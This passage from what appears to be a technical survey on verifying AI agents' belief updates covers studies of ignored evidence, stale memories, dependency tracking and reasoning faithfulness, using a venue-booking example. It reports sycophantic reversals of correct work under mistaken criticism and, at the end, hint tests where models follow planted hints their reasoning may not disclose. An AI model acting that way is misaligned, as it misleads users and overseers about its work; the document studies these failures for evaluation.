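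The agent needs a sound reason to keep its conclusion. For example, it could write back and learn that the room holds 35 people with tables but can fit 50 in rows of chairs. If it assumes without checking that the message is a mistake, it has ignored the evidence.

If the agent starts searching for another hall at step 61, its plan has changed, even if it doesn't say so. It is more worrying if the agent acknowledges the contrary evidence but changes nothing. In *DERELAB (2026)*, a test of reasoning about conclusions that new facts can overturn, GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the time that new evidence weakened a conclusion, but its answer about the conclusion itself was right only 20.3% of the time.

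### How far a belief should move

Suppose that before the message, the odds that Venue A is suitable are 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that such a message is ten times likelier if the hall is unsuitable than if it is suitable. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

odds after the message = 4 × 1/10 = 0.4

Odds of 0.4 to 1 are a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The hall might still be suitable, because the message might describe a different seating plan, but the agent should no longer rely on the hall without asking.

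A verifier can usually tell that the probability should fall, but not that it should fall to 29%, because nobody has measured the starting odds or the likelihood ratio behind that figure. If the message were only three times as likely for an unsuitable hall as for a suitable one, the probability would fall to 57%, and if it were thirty times as likely, to 12%. Agents also rarely state probabilities, so a verifier often has to infer them from actions, such as whether the agent withheld the deposit until the venue replied.

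A verifier can score the direction of a revision separately from its size. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning (2026)* grades how a model revises its diagnoses from 1 to 5. A model scores 1 if it ignores important new evidence or moves in the wrong direction. It scores 3 if it moves in the right direction but doesn't properly account for the strength of the evidence or how plausible each diagnosis was beforehand. To score 5, it must also avoid counting related findings twice. For example, if the venue's system sent the same notice twice and the agent treated the copies as independent evidence, the agent would lower the probability to 4% instead of 29%.

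Developers can test the size of an agent's belief changes over many updates without knowing the right answer for any one of them. A rational agent can't expect its confidence to rise or fall on average, because if it expected to become less confident, it should already be less confident. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a hall is suitable, and that unsuitable halls send such a message half the time and suitable ones 5% of the time. In 14% of cases the agent will see a message and its confidence should drop to 29%. In the other 86% it will see none and its confidence should rise to 88%. Weighted by how often each case occurs, its average confidence is still 80%.

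*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models choose experiments in chemistry and biology. The researchers plotted each change in belief against the belief before it. A downward slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, a sign of overreaction to new data. An upward slope means the agent sticks to its earlier view. Errors in measuring beliefs also produce a downward slope, because an unusually high reading tends to precede a lower one. After correcting for these errors, the researchers still found that all five models overreacted.

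An earlier paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), found the opposite error. Larger models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, but every model changed its beliefs too little. The models and tasks were very different, so a verifier can't assume that agents will err in one direction.

### Unused evidence in scientific work

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents treat evidence. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out the structure of an unknown molecule. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, and each model ran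 in two simple harnesses.

To study the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of 626 runs as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. The model then linked related steps, such as a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. In the meeting run, "Venue A seats 40" would be a hypothesis and the venue's message would be evidence. If no link led from the message to a later judgement or hypothesis, the run would count as one in which the agent ignored evidence.

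Evidence was ignored in 68% of the runs, and 53% contained a hypothesis that the agent never tested. In 71% the agent never revised a hypothesis at all. Only 26% contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence. The figures differed by model:

| Share of runs with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
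| A revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, explaining that simulations can have errors. Simulation error is a poor explanation because the six hydrogens follow from the proposed structure, but a verifier that accepted any stated reason would have passed this step.

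Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks such as training a model to predict material properties. When agents had to identify ions or molecules, they improved only when given nearly the whole run. The choice of harness made little difference, accounting for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

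The 26% is a share of all runs, not just those in which contrary evidence appeared, and an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. The 68% is also hard to interpret because it includes every run with even one unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. The share of runs with an unused result was higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required hypotheses (60%), perhaps because many results in a routine procedure only confirm that a step worked.

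The labelling probably inflated the 68% as well. The model had to leave out any link it was unsure of and support the rest with quotations, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would count as ignored. The model also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a link to a much later conclusion. Experts who reviewed 25 of the runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but reviewing the links a model has drawn is a better test of those links than of whether it missed any. A developer who suspects that an agent updated its conclusion without saying so can edit the evidence and rerun the agent, as a later section explains.

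### Newer agents and evidence known to be decisive

The three models are also old. More recent experiments use newer models and avoid much of the labelling problem by building worlds in which the researchers know what each piece of evidence implies.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) created simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. The agent could raise, lower or block gene activity and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A grader that checked only the organisms' health would have given it full marks.

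Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every fault and every experiment, so they knew which results separated the true fault from the other possible faults. Agents saw at least one such result in 91% of the sessions where one was possible, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they saw one. They typically ran 16 more experiments after the first such result, so it came early enough for them to use. In one session, three consecutive experiments pointed away from gene G008, and the agent still blamed G008 fourteen experiments later.

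To find the cause, they gave seven models the records of finished sessions. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the record included what each rival explanation predicted for each experiment, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. They could find and interpret decisive evidence but often didn't know what their own hypothesis implied. In the meeting run, an agent might read "35" and not connect it to the 40 guests.

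An agent can also fail to find contrary evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents questions about fictional worlds, each with a small collection of documents to search. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

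The suggestion also made Sol's searches 41 points less likely to return any evidence for the right answer. A verifier that only checked how the agent handled contrary evidence would often have found none to examine. GLM-5's searches returned such evidence as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 21 points. The verifier therefore needs to check whether the agent looked for contrary evidence, opened what it found, and used what it read.

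An agent may open a document without using what it says. In another experiment, the first search result supported the wrong answer. Opus 5 adopted that answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right one, and in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. These documents were only a sentence or two long, so the rates may differ in real research.

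Some of the newest models still misjudge evidence, in different directions. *NIBench (2026)* has agents use brain-imaging data to decide whether scientific claims are supported, contradicted or undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 made 18 judgements that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, compared with 7 and 22 for GPT-6 Astra.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Much of the difficulty in these studies comes from having to reconstruct what the agent believed. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) instead require the agent to record its beliefs. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives each hypothesis an entry that contains the hypothesis, an observable prediction, and the probability the agent assigns to the hypothesis. Luo and colleagues' framework, described in the previous section, also has the agent record its beliefs, but the protocol adds a permanent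 log that links every change in probability to a particular piece of evidence.

The software lets the agent change a probability only if the agent attaches evidence and, for computations and analyses, certifies that the result is trustworthy. It also lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks the hypothesis as dormant and gives a reason.

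In the meeting run, the hypothesis "Venue A is suitable" would start at a probability of 0.80 and drop to 0.29 after the agent attached the venue's message. This is still above the 0.2 threshold, so the software would reject an attempt to mark the hypothesis as refuted, and the agent would have to ask the venue for more information or set the hypothesis aside. A verifier could read the whole sequence from the log.

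Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces would favour, and why. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and either reached a verdict on each one or set it aside. Some of its beliefs changed a good deal. For one family of compounds, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It refined the idea into a new hypothesis with a probability of 0.58, which it lowered to 0.18 after further evidence.

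They also compared the agent with one that made and revised plans but didn't use the protocol, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. Part of this difference comes from the setup, since only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording updates. The comparison shows that the protocol makes revision visible, but doesn't measure whether the protocol makes conclusions more accurate.

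Weaker models used the protocol less well. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran computations and never attached the results to any of them. A verifier has to compare the log with the tool results, because the log won't include evidence that the agent never attached.

The agent also chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so it can follow every rule and still give contrary results too little weight. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest that an independent agent or program could check the evidence.

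In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) address the difficulty that Gogleva and colleagues found with predictions. Their agent keeps several competing causal models and records what each one predicts before every experiment, so a wrong prediction is easy to spot and the agent can't reinterpret it afterwards. The agent must also check each revised model against all earlier results. With this framework, GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 7% to 56% on a benchmark of unfamiliar physical laws. The framework changes several things at once, so recording predictions may account for only part of the gain.

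### Giving up a correct conclusion

An agent can also change its conclusion too easily. Suppose the venue has confirmed in writing that the hall holds 50, and the user asks, "Are you sure it's big enough?" If the user would be equally likely to ask this about a suitable hall and an unsuitable one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that the hall is suitable shouldn't change. The agent could check the confirmation again, but it has no reason to cancel the booking.

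Models often change their answers when a user challenges them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user only asked whether they were sure, and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested five of Google's Gemini models on work that included computer code and professional reports. An agent makes a *false reversal* when mistaken criticism leads it to spoil correct work, and a *missed correction* when it leaves a real fault in place after valid criticism. When simulated users complained about code without naming a failing case, the models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements. Their confidence fell by about as much for code that met the requirements as for code that didn't.

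As a remedy, Bui has the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. Bui also tells the agent to keep verified work and ask for details when a complaint is vague, and to investigate when an objection is specific. In the test on code, this reduced false reversals to one in 6,130 judgements.

The record helped more when agents wrote it before reading the complaint. In a smaller test on reports and calculations, standard agents spoiled 55% of the correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. Agents that wrote the record beforehand spoiled 12%, while those that wrote the same record after reading the complaint spoiled 45%. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of its 15 correct drafts even without the method. In longer coding sessions, however, it made unnecessary edits after 58% of mistaken complaints, and the method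 lowered that to 23%.

Telling an agent to stand firm is a poor substitute. Bui found that stronger instructions to resist criticism prevented false reversals by making models reject valid hints as well. A test of revision therefore needs both kinds of criticism, and Bui combines the results as

balanced accuracy = ((1 − false reversal rate) + successful correction rate) / 2

An agent that never changes anything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so does one that gives in to every criticism and fixes every real fault. In the test on reports, standard agents fixed 96% of the flawed drafts after valid criticism and had a balanced accuracy of 71%. Agents with a record written beforehand fixed 92% and had a balanced accuracy of 90%.

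Counting how often an agent changes its mind doesn't show whether the changes were justified. *FIGS (2026)* applied an existing measure of this kind to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence. The measure counts a change of position as a fault, and it recorded one in 25 of the conversations. A verifier has to know whether the earlier position was correct and whether the new message contained any evidence against it.

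The verifier also has to check the agent's beliefs during the run. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating (2026)* tests beliefs that connected robots share. With three of the storage formats, accuracy fell to between 20% and 25% at the step where most cases introduced weak or conflicting evidence, then recovered to between 62% and 81% at the next step. A check at the end would have missed most of the drop. In the meeting run, an agent that lost confidence in a good hall for a few steps might cancel the booking, then regain its confidence after another group had taken the hall.

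## Checking what else must change when an assumption fails

Suppose the agent in the meeting run reads the venue's message at step 60, accepts that Venue A holds only 35 people, and books another hall at step 70. It has corrected the belief that the message contradicted. But the caterer may still have Venue A's address, the invitation may still list it, and the company may have paid a deposit for a hall it won't use. The message doesn't mention any of these, so the agent has to work out what else depended on its mistaken belief about the capacity. A verifier has to work this out too, to tell whether the agent missed anything.

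### The theory of changing beliefs

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described *truth maintenance systems*, programs that store each belief together with its justifications. Each justification lists the other beliefs it relies on. A belief stands as long as every belief listed in at least one of its justifications stands. The justifications must also lead back to starting assumptions instead of going in a circle. When an assumption fails, the program follows the justifications forward, withdraws every belief that has lost all its support, and keeps the rest.

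An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows why the reasons for a belief matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. Listing what each man believed beforehand wouldn't show whose view of Smith should change, because the two lists would be the same.

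Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to add or remove a belief without giving up more than necessary. Their account is known as AGM, after their initials. To remove a proposition, they take the largest subsets of the old beliefs that don't imply it, select some of these subsets, and keep what the selected ones have in common. To add a new fact p that may conflict with the old beliefs K, the standard method first removes the opposite of p and then adds p:

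K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ∗ stands for revision, ÷ for removal and + for addition.

At step 60 the agent's plan contains three statements: the meeting is in Venue A, 40 people will attend, and everyone will have a seat. These can't all be true if Venue A has only 35 seats. The agent could make the plan consistent by changing the venue, uninviting five guests or letting five people stand. Minimal change rules out dropping all three statements, but it doesn't determine which one to drop. AGM theorists choose by ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how valuable each one is, and giving up the least entrenched first. In an agent's work, the user's requirements should rank above the agent's own choices, so the agent should change the venue. A verifier without such a ranking might accept a plan in which the agent cut the guest list to 35 without telling the user.

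Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguished two reasons for changing a belief. *Revision* responds to new information about a world that has stayed the same, while *update* responds to a change in the world. The encyclopedia gives the example of a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that it holds a book can conclude that there is no magazine. But if they learn instead that a person has since put a book on the table, they can't conclude this, because the magazine may still be there.

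This distinction affects which of the agent's steps a verifier should blame. If the venue has just put up a partition wall, the hall did hold 50 at step 20, and the agent's choice was correct at the time. The verifier should then look for mistakes only from step 60 onward. If the website was wrong all along, the choice was based on a false belief. The agent may still have been reasonable to trust the venue's own website, but it would be at fault if it had opened a floor plan at step 22 that showed 35 seats.

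The distinction also changes what the agent has to recheck. A new wall gives it no reason to doubt the website's other facts, but a wrong capacity does, so the agent should also recheck the price and wheelchair access if it read them on the same page.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed storing each belief with the time it refers to. "Holds 50 at step 20" and "holds 35 at step 60" can both be true, and a verifier that keeps both can judge each action by the facts at the time. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) objected that their formal account of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI, but a verifier can record times without adopting the whole account. The harder practical problem is that a message like the venue's may leave unclear whether the hall changed or the website was wrong. In that case, the agent should ask.

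### The meeting run as a graph

Suppose that by step 60 the agent has paid Venue A a $9,000 deposit with finance's approval, ordered the catering, sent the invitation and filled in the budget sheet. The dependencies form a graph, with an arrow from each fact to whatever relies on it:

capacity of 50 → choice of Venue A → deposit, catering address, invitation, budget line

Other parts of the work have different supports:

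| Item | What it relies on | After the capacity drops to 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of Venue A | Capacity, number of guests, price, wheelchair access | Recheck first |
| $9,000 deposit | Choice of Venue A, finance's approval | Recheck, and ask for a refund if the hall changes |
| Catering address | Choice of Venue A | Recheck |
| Invitation | Choice of Venue A, dates | Recheck, and notify the guests if the hall changes |
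| Budget line for the hall | Price of Venue A | Recheck, and include any part of the deposit the venue keeps |
| Number of meals | 40 guests | Stands |
| Need for wheelchair access | The user's message at step 5 | Stands, and applies to any new hall |
| Choice of caterer | Venue A's recommendation, or the company's list of approved suppliers | Stands, because the approved list is reason enough |

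The last row is an example of a conclusion that survives because it has another support. Its structure differs from that of the first row:

Venue A is suitable = seats 40 ∧ fits the budget ∧ has wheelchair access

the caterer is suitable = Venue A recommends it ∨ it is on the approved list

Here ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The hall is ruled out if any one condition fails, but the agent needs another caterer only if both reasons fail. Plain arrows don't show this difference, so a verifier also has to record whether a conclusion needs all of its supports or just one.

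Rechecking an item doesn't always lead to a change. If the venue replies that 50 people fit when the chairs are in rows, the agent can keep the hall and everything that depends on that choice. The agent should decide whether to keep the hall before it edits the catering order. A verifier should accept an unchanged invitation if the agent confirmed that the hall was still suitable, but reject it if the agent never checked.

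A truth maintenance system can withdraw a belief by changing its label, but an agent that has already acted on the belief must also deal with the effects of its actions. The deposit remains paid until the venue returns it, and 40 people still have the old invitation. Finance approved a payment to Venue A, so a large payment to another hall needs a new approval.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends that agents keep a record of unresolved checks so that later revisions address them. A verifier can keep a similar list. At step 60 it adds every item that relied on the old capacity, and it removes each item once the agent has changed or confirmed it. Any item left when the agent stops is a missed consequence. Some items also have a deadline. If the agent pays Venue A the balance at step 75, while the choice of hall is still open, it has made a costly mistake even if it later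 corrects every document.

A simple state check can catch some of these failures without a graph, for example by testing whether the addresses on the hall booking, the catering order and the invitation match. But this check would miss an agent's failure to ask for the deposit back, because all three addresses would still match.

### Withdrawing too much

An agent can also discard conclusions that are still sound, for example by cancelling the caterer because Venue A had recommended it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models for this error. The simplest task was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again. In half the cases, the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should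 have stayed the same.

Every model answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Letting them write a brief reason first raised accuracy to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. In some of the written reasons, the model seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as ruled out.

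An instruction to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of problems in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading agents have, so the rates may not carry over. But any test of this kind needs cases where the answer should stay the same. If Park and colleagues had used only cases where the answer should change, the models would have appeared to handle withdrawn evidence well.

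### STALE and consequences that nobody mentions

In the priority task, the model is told exactly which fact no longer holds. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) study the harder case where a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, has 400 scenarios in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

In a *direct* conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so a plan that relies on cycling no longer makes sense. The effect of Venue A's capacity on the catering address is another example.

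Each scenario has three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old belief, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan that says the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation without mentioning either remark, such as a plan for this week's commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

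| System | Direct conflict: asked / false premise / unprompted | Propagated conflict: asked / false premise / unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

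Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model, and newer ones may do better. When asked directly, it recognised 92% of the direct conflicts, but it corrected the user's false premise in only 30% of them. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% but used the new information unprompted in only 39%. The agent in the meeting run could therefore correctly tell a verifier that Venue A is too small and still send the caterer there.

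Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that asked directly or contained a false premise. When it did, the system still answered 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions incorrectly. With the new evidence available, it also failed 79% of the questions that required it to use that evidence unprompted.

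The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence and retrieved three existing entries for comparison. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. The old and new entries then both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

CUPMEM, the prototype Chao and colleagues built in response, makes this decision when new evidence arrives. A language model labels each potentially affected memory as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. The system searches beyond the attribute that changed, so after news of a broken leg, it also checks memories of the user's travel habits. It later answers the user's questions from the memories it has marked as current. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

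Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. On unprompted use, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without a special memory system.

Some of the expected inferences are also debatable, even though human experts reviewed every scenario and the automated judge agreed with people on 95.8% of its verdicts. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant might reasonably ask before dropping the old belief.

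### PACMI and the value of known links

The models in STALE have to infer that a broken leg affects a commute. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the system a graph of how its memories depend on one another. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI marks that memory as superseded and follows the links. A claim that the old memory supported now needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes a historical record. All other memories stay active, even those about the same topic.

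In the paper's example, a hotel sells out after the agent has recommended it. The old record of its availability is superseded, the claim based on that record needs verification, and the decision to book becomes a historical record. A memory with similar wording that doesn't depend on the hotel's availability stays active.

The test, from October 2026, has 100 cases, each with one question about the current situation, one about the past, and one that contains a false premise. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the strongest alternative. The whole difference came from the false-premise questions.

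However, human annotators supplied PACMI's dependency links, which the strongest alternative didn't have. Every case also has the same chain of three memories, so the correct labels follow from the graph. PACMI found every affected memory, which shows that it follows links correctly but not that it could find the links in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues make both points themselves.

Following the links improved the answers less than the separate check for false premises did. Without the links, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Removing the false-premise check lowered accuracy from 99% to 83%. The links may have helped less because each case has only six older memories and the model that wrote the answers could usually see the new evidence anyway. They may matter more in a run with hundreds of records, but this experiment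 doesn't test that.

PACMI also cannot represent alternative supports. It changes the label of any memory that a chain of links reaches, so it would flag the choice of caterer in the meeting run even though the approved list is enough to justify it. The benchmark contains no such case.

One comparison supports keeping outdated facts. A system that rewrote its memories in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI, which kept the original text, answered all of them correctly. If the agent in the meeting run overwrites "50" with "35" in its notes, a verifier that relies on those notes can't tell that the choice at step 20 was reasonable.

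### Inherited constraints that go unchecked

Even when every link is available, an agent has to decide which ones to follow. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (August 2026), Nakayashiki gave agents six short memories from earlier work at a company and let them inspect the source records behind two of them. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and was now prohibited. In the critical cases, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The agents then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the option the current record approved.

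In the main run, the agents checked the source of the prohibition only 20% of the time. When the prohibition was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it, and in two further runs, about 75% did. The agents always used both checks, but usually on other memories. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the memory and left the rest, they checked its source 67% of the time. Wording that made the matter seem settled apparently discouraged them from checking.

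Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two records the agents had asked for with the record on which the prohibition was based. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the agents could evidently interpret the new record once they saw it. The experiments used 16 models in total, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

This intervention can't be used in practice because it requires knowing in advance which memory is stale. With two checks, a one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options worked just as well, raising correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The rule had an advantage, though, because the stale memory prohibited the option that the situation made attractive. Showing the date of the latest source record did not help. With four checks, agents inspected the right source 89% of the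 time without any rule.

The experiments use small, scripted sets of memories, and they don't show how often inherited constraints go out of date in real companies. They do illustrate a failure that outcome grading would easily miss. Suppose the agent in the meeting run inherits a note from last year that rules out Venue B because its lift is broken. The venue has since repaired the lift, but the agent never checks and books a more expensive hall. The hall is suitable and within budget, and the agent has broken no rule. To catch the mistake, a verifier has to check whether the agent opened the source its decision depended on.

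### Where the links come from

PACMI's graph came with the benchmark, but ordinary runs don't include one. The agent can instead declare the links as it works. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Tether. In one of its simulated histories, a software library uses a model signed with a digital key, and the library, model and key all pass a security check. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked. The user then asks the agent to publish the library, whose record still shows that it passed.

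An agent whose memory held only separate facts published 62% of the items that had stopped passing because something they depended on had failed. Tether stores the exact versions each verdict relies on and marks the verdict unsettled when any of them fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

A better model can't always make up for missing links. Suppose two histories are identical except that the key has been revoked in one of them. If the agent's context doesn't mention the key, the agent reads the same text in both cases and has no basis for deciding differently. It can only check the library again or take the risk. A verifier has the same problem if it examines a publication without the earlier message about the key.

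Declared links can be incomplete. When the conversation stated the dependencies in the same session as the verdict, Tether recorded 99.8% of them. When it stated them in separate sessions, the share of failing items that the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A missing link leaves an outdated conclusion in place, whereas a false one only causes an unnecessary check. An agent that fails to identify that the catering address depends on the hall will probably neither declare the link nor correct the address, and a verifier that relies on the agent's declarations will miss the error too.

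*Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier that follows recorded links back from each proposed statement and accepts the statement only if every record it reaches still holds. The paper proves that withdrawing a premise removes exactly the records linked to it as dependents, but the proof can't guarantee that those links are correct.

A verifier can also infer links from *data flow*, the movement of information from one step to another. If the address on the catering order matches the one on Venue A's website, the agent probably copied it. This method doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but it misses influences that leave no matching text. For example, the capacity of 50 determined the choice of hall, but the figure may not appear in the booking. A verifier could instead assume that each step depends on every step before it, but a run of 300 steps would then have 44,850 links,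 and almost any change would call every later step into question.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, finds that existing systems often record sources and tool calls but have limited ways to connect them to individual claims. None of the benchmarks it lists tests the whole chain from source to final action.

A language model can fill some of the gaps by judging which earlier statements a new observation affects. *TRACE* (2026) splits this into two steps. A scanner first proposes many possible conflicts, and a verifier then checks each pair against the original observations and their order in time. Two statements can share a topic without conflicting. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. The verifier checks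 only the pairs the scanner proposes, so it can reject false conflicts but can't find ones the scanner missed.

The third source is the task's author, who can write down the links before any agent starts. These links don't depend on the agent's honesty or on a model's guesses, and an expert can review them. But they take time to write, and the author can't foresee every choice. For example, an agent might hire a bus from the station to Venue A and forget to redirect it after changing venues. If the author didn't anticipate the bus, no link would cover it. The author could instead write a general rule that no active order may contain the address of a venue the agent has dropped. This would catch the bus if the order listed that address, but not if it listed only a stop around the corner.

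## What written reasoning can show, and testing it by changing the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before each action, and a verifier can often find the dependencies it is looking for in this text. In the meeting run, the agent might write at step 61, "Venue A holds only 35 people, so I need another hall." If this is accurate, the verifier knows why the agent started searching. But the agent could have written the same sentence even if it was going to look for a cheaper hall anyway.

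### The log and the written reasoning

The phrase "reasoning path" can refer to two records. The *log* lists the agent's actions and the tools' results. The harness and the environment produce it, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account. The *written reasoning*, or *chain of thought*, is text that the model generates before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

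A verifier can use the log to check whether the agent had the evidence for an action before it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Suppose a customer wants a refund of charge C2, and the agent looks up C1, which is for the same amount, then refunds C2. The refund may be correct, but the agent never checked C2. In cases that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness.

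An agent may retrieve a fact without using it. One of the scientific agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied retrieved 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and then guessed without consulting the list. Lin and colleagues point out that a log records what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on. Written reasoning seems to provide this missing information, so its value to a verifier depends on how accurately it reports what the model relied on.

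### What models leave out of their reasoning

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint and check whether a model that follows it mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in another, the answer came from an answer key obtained without permission. Over 41,832 runs, including those without hints, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

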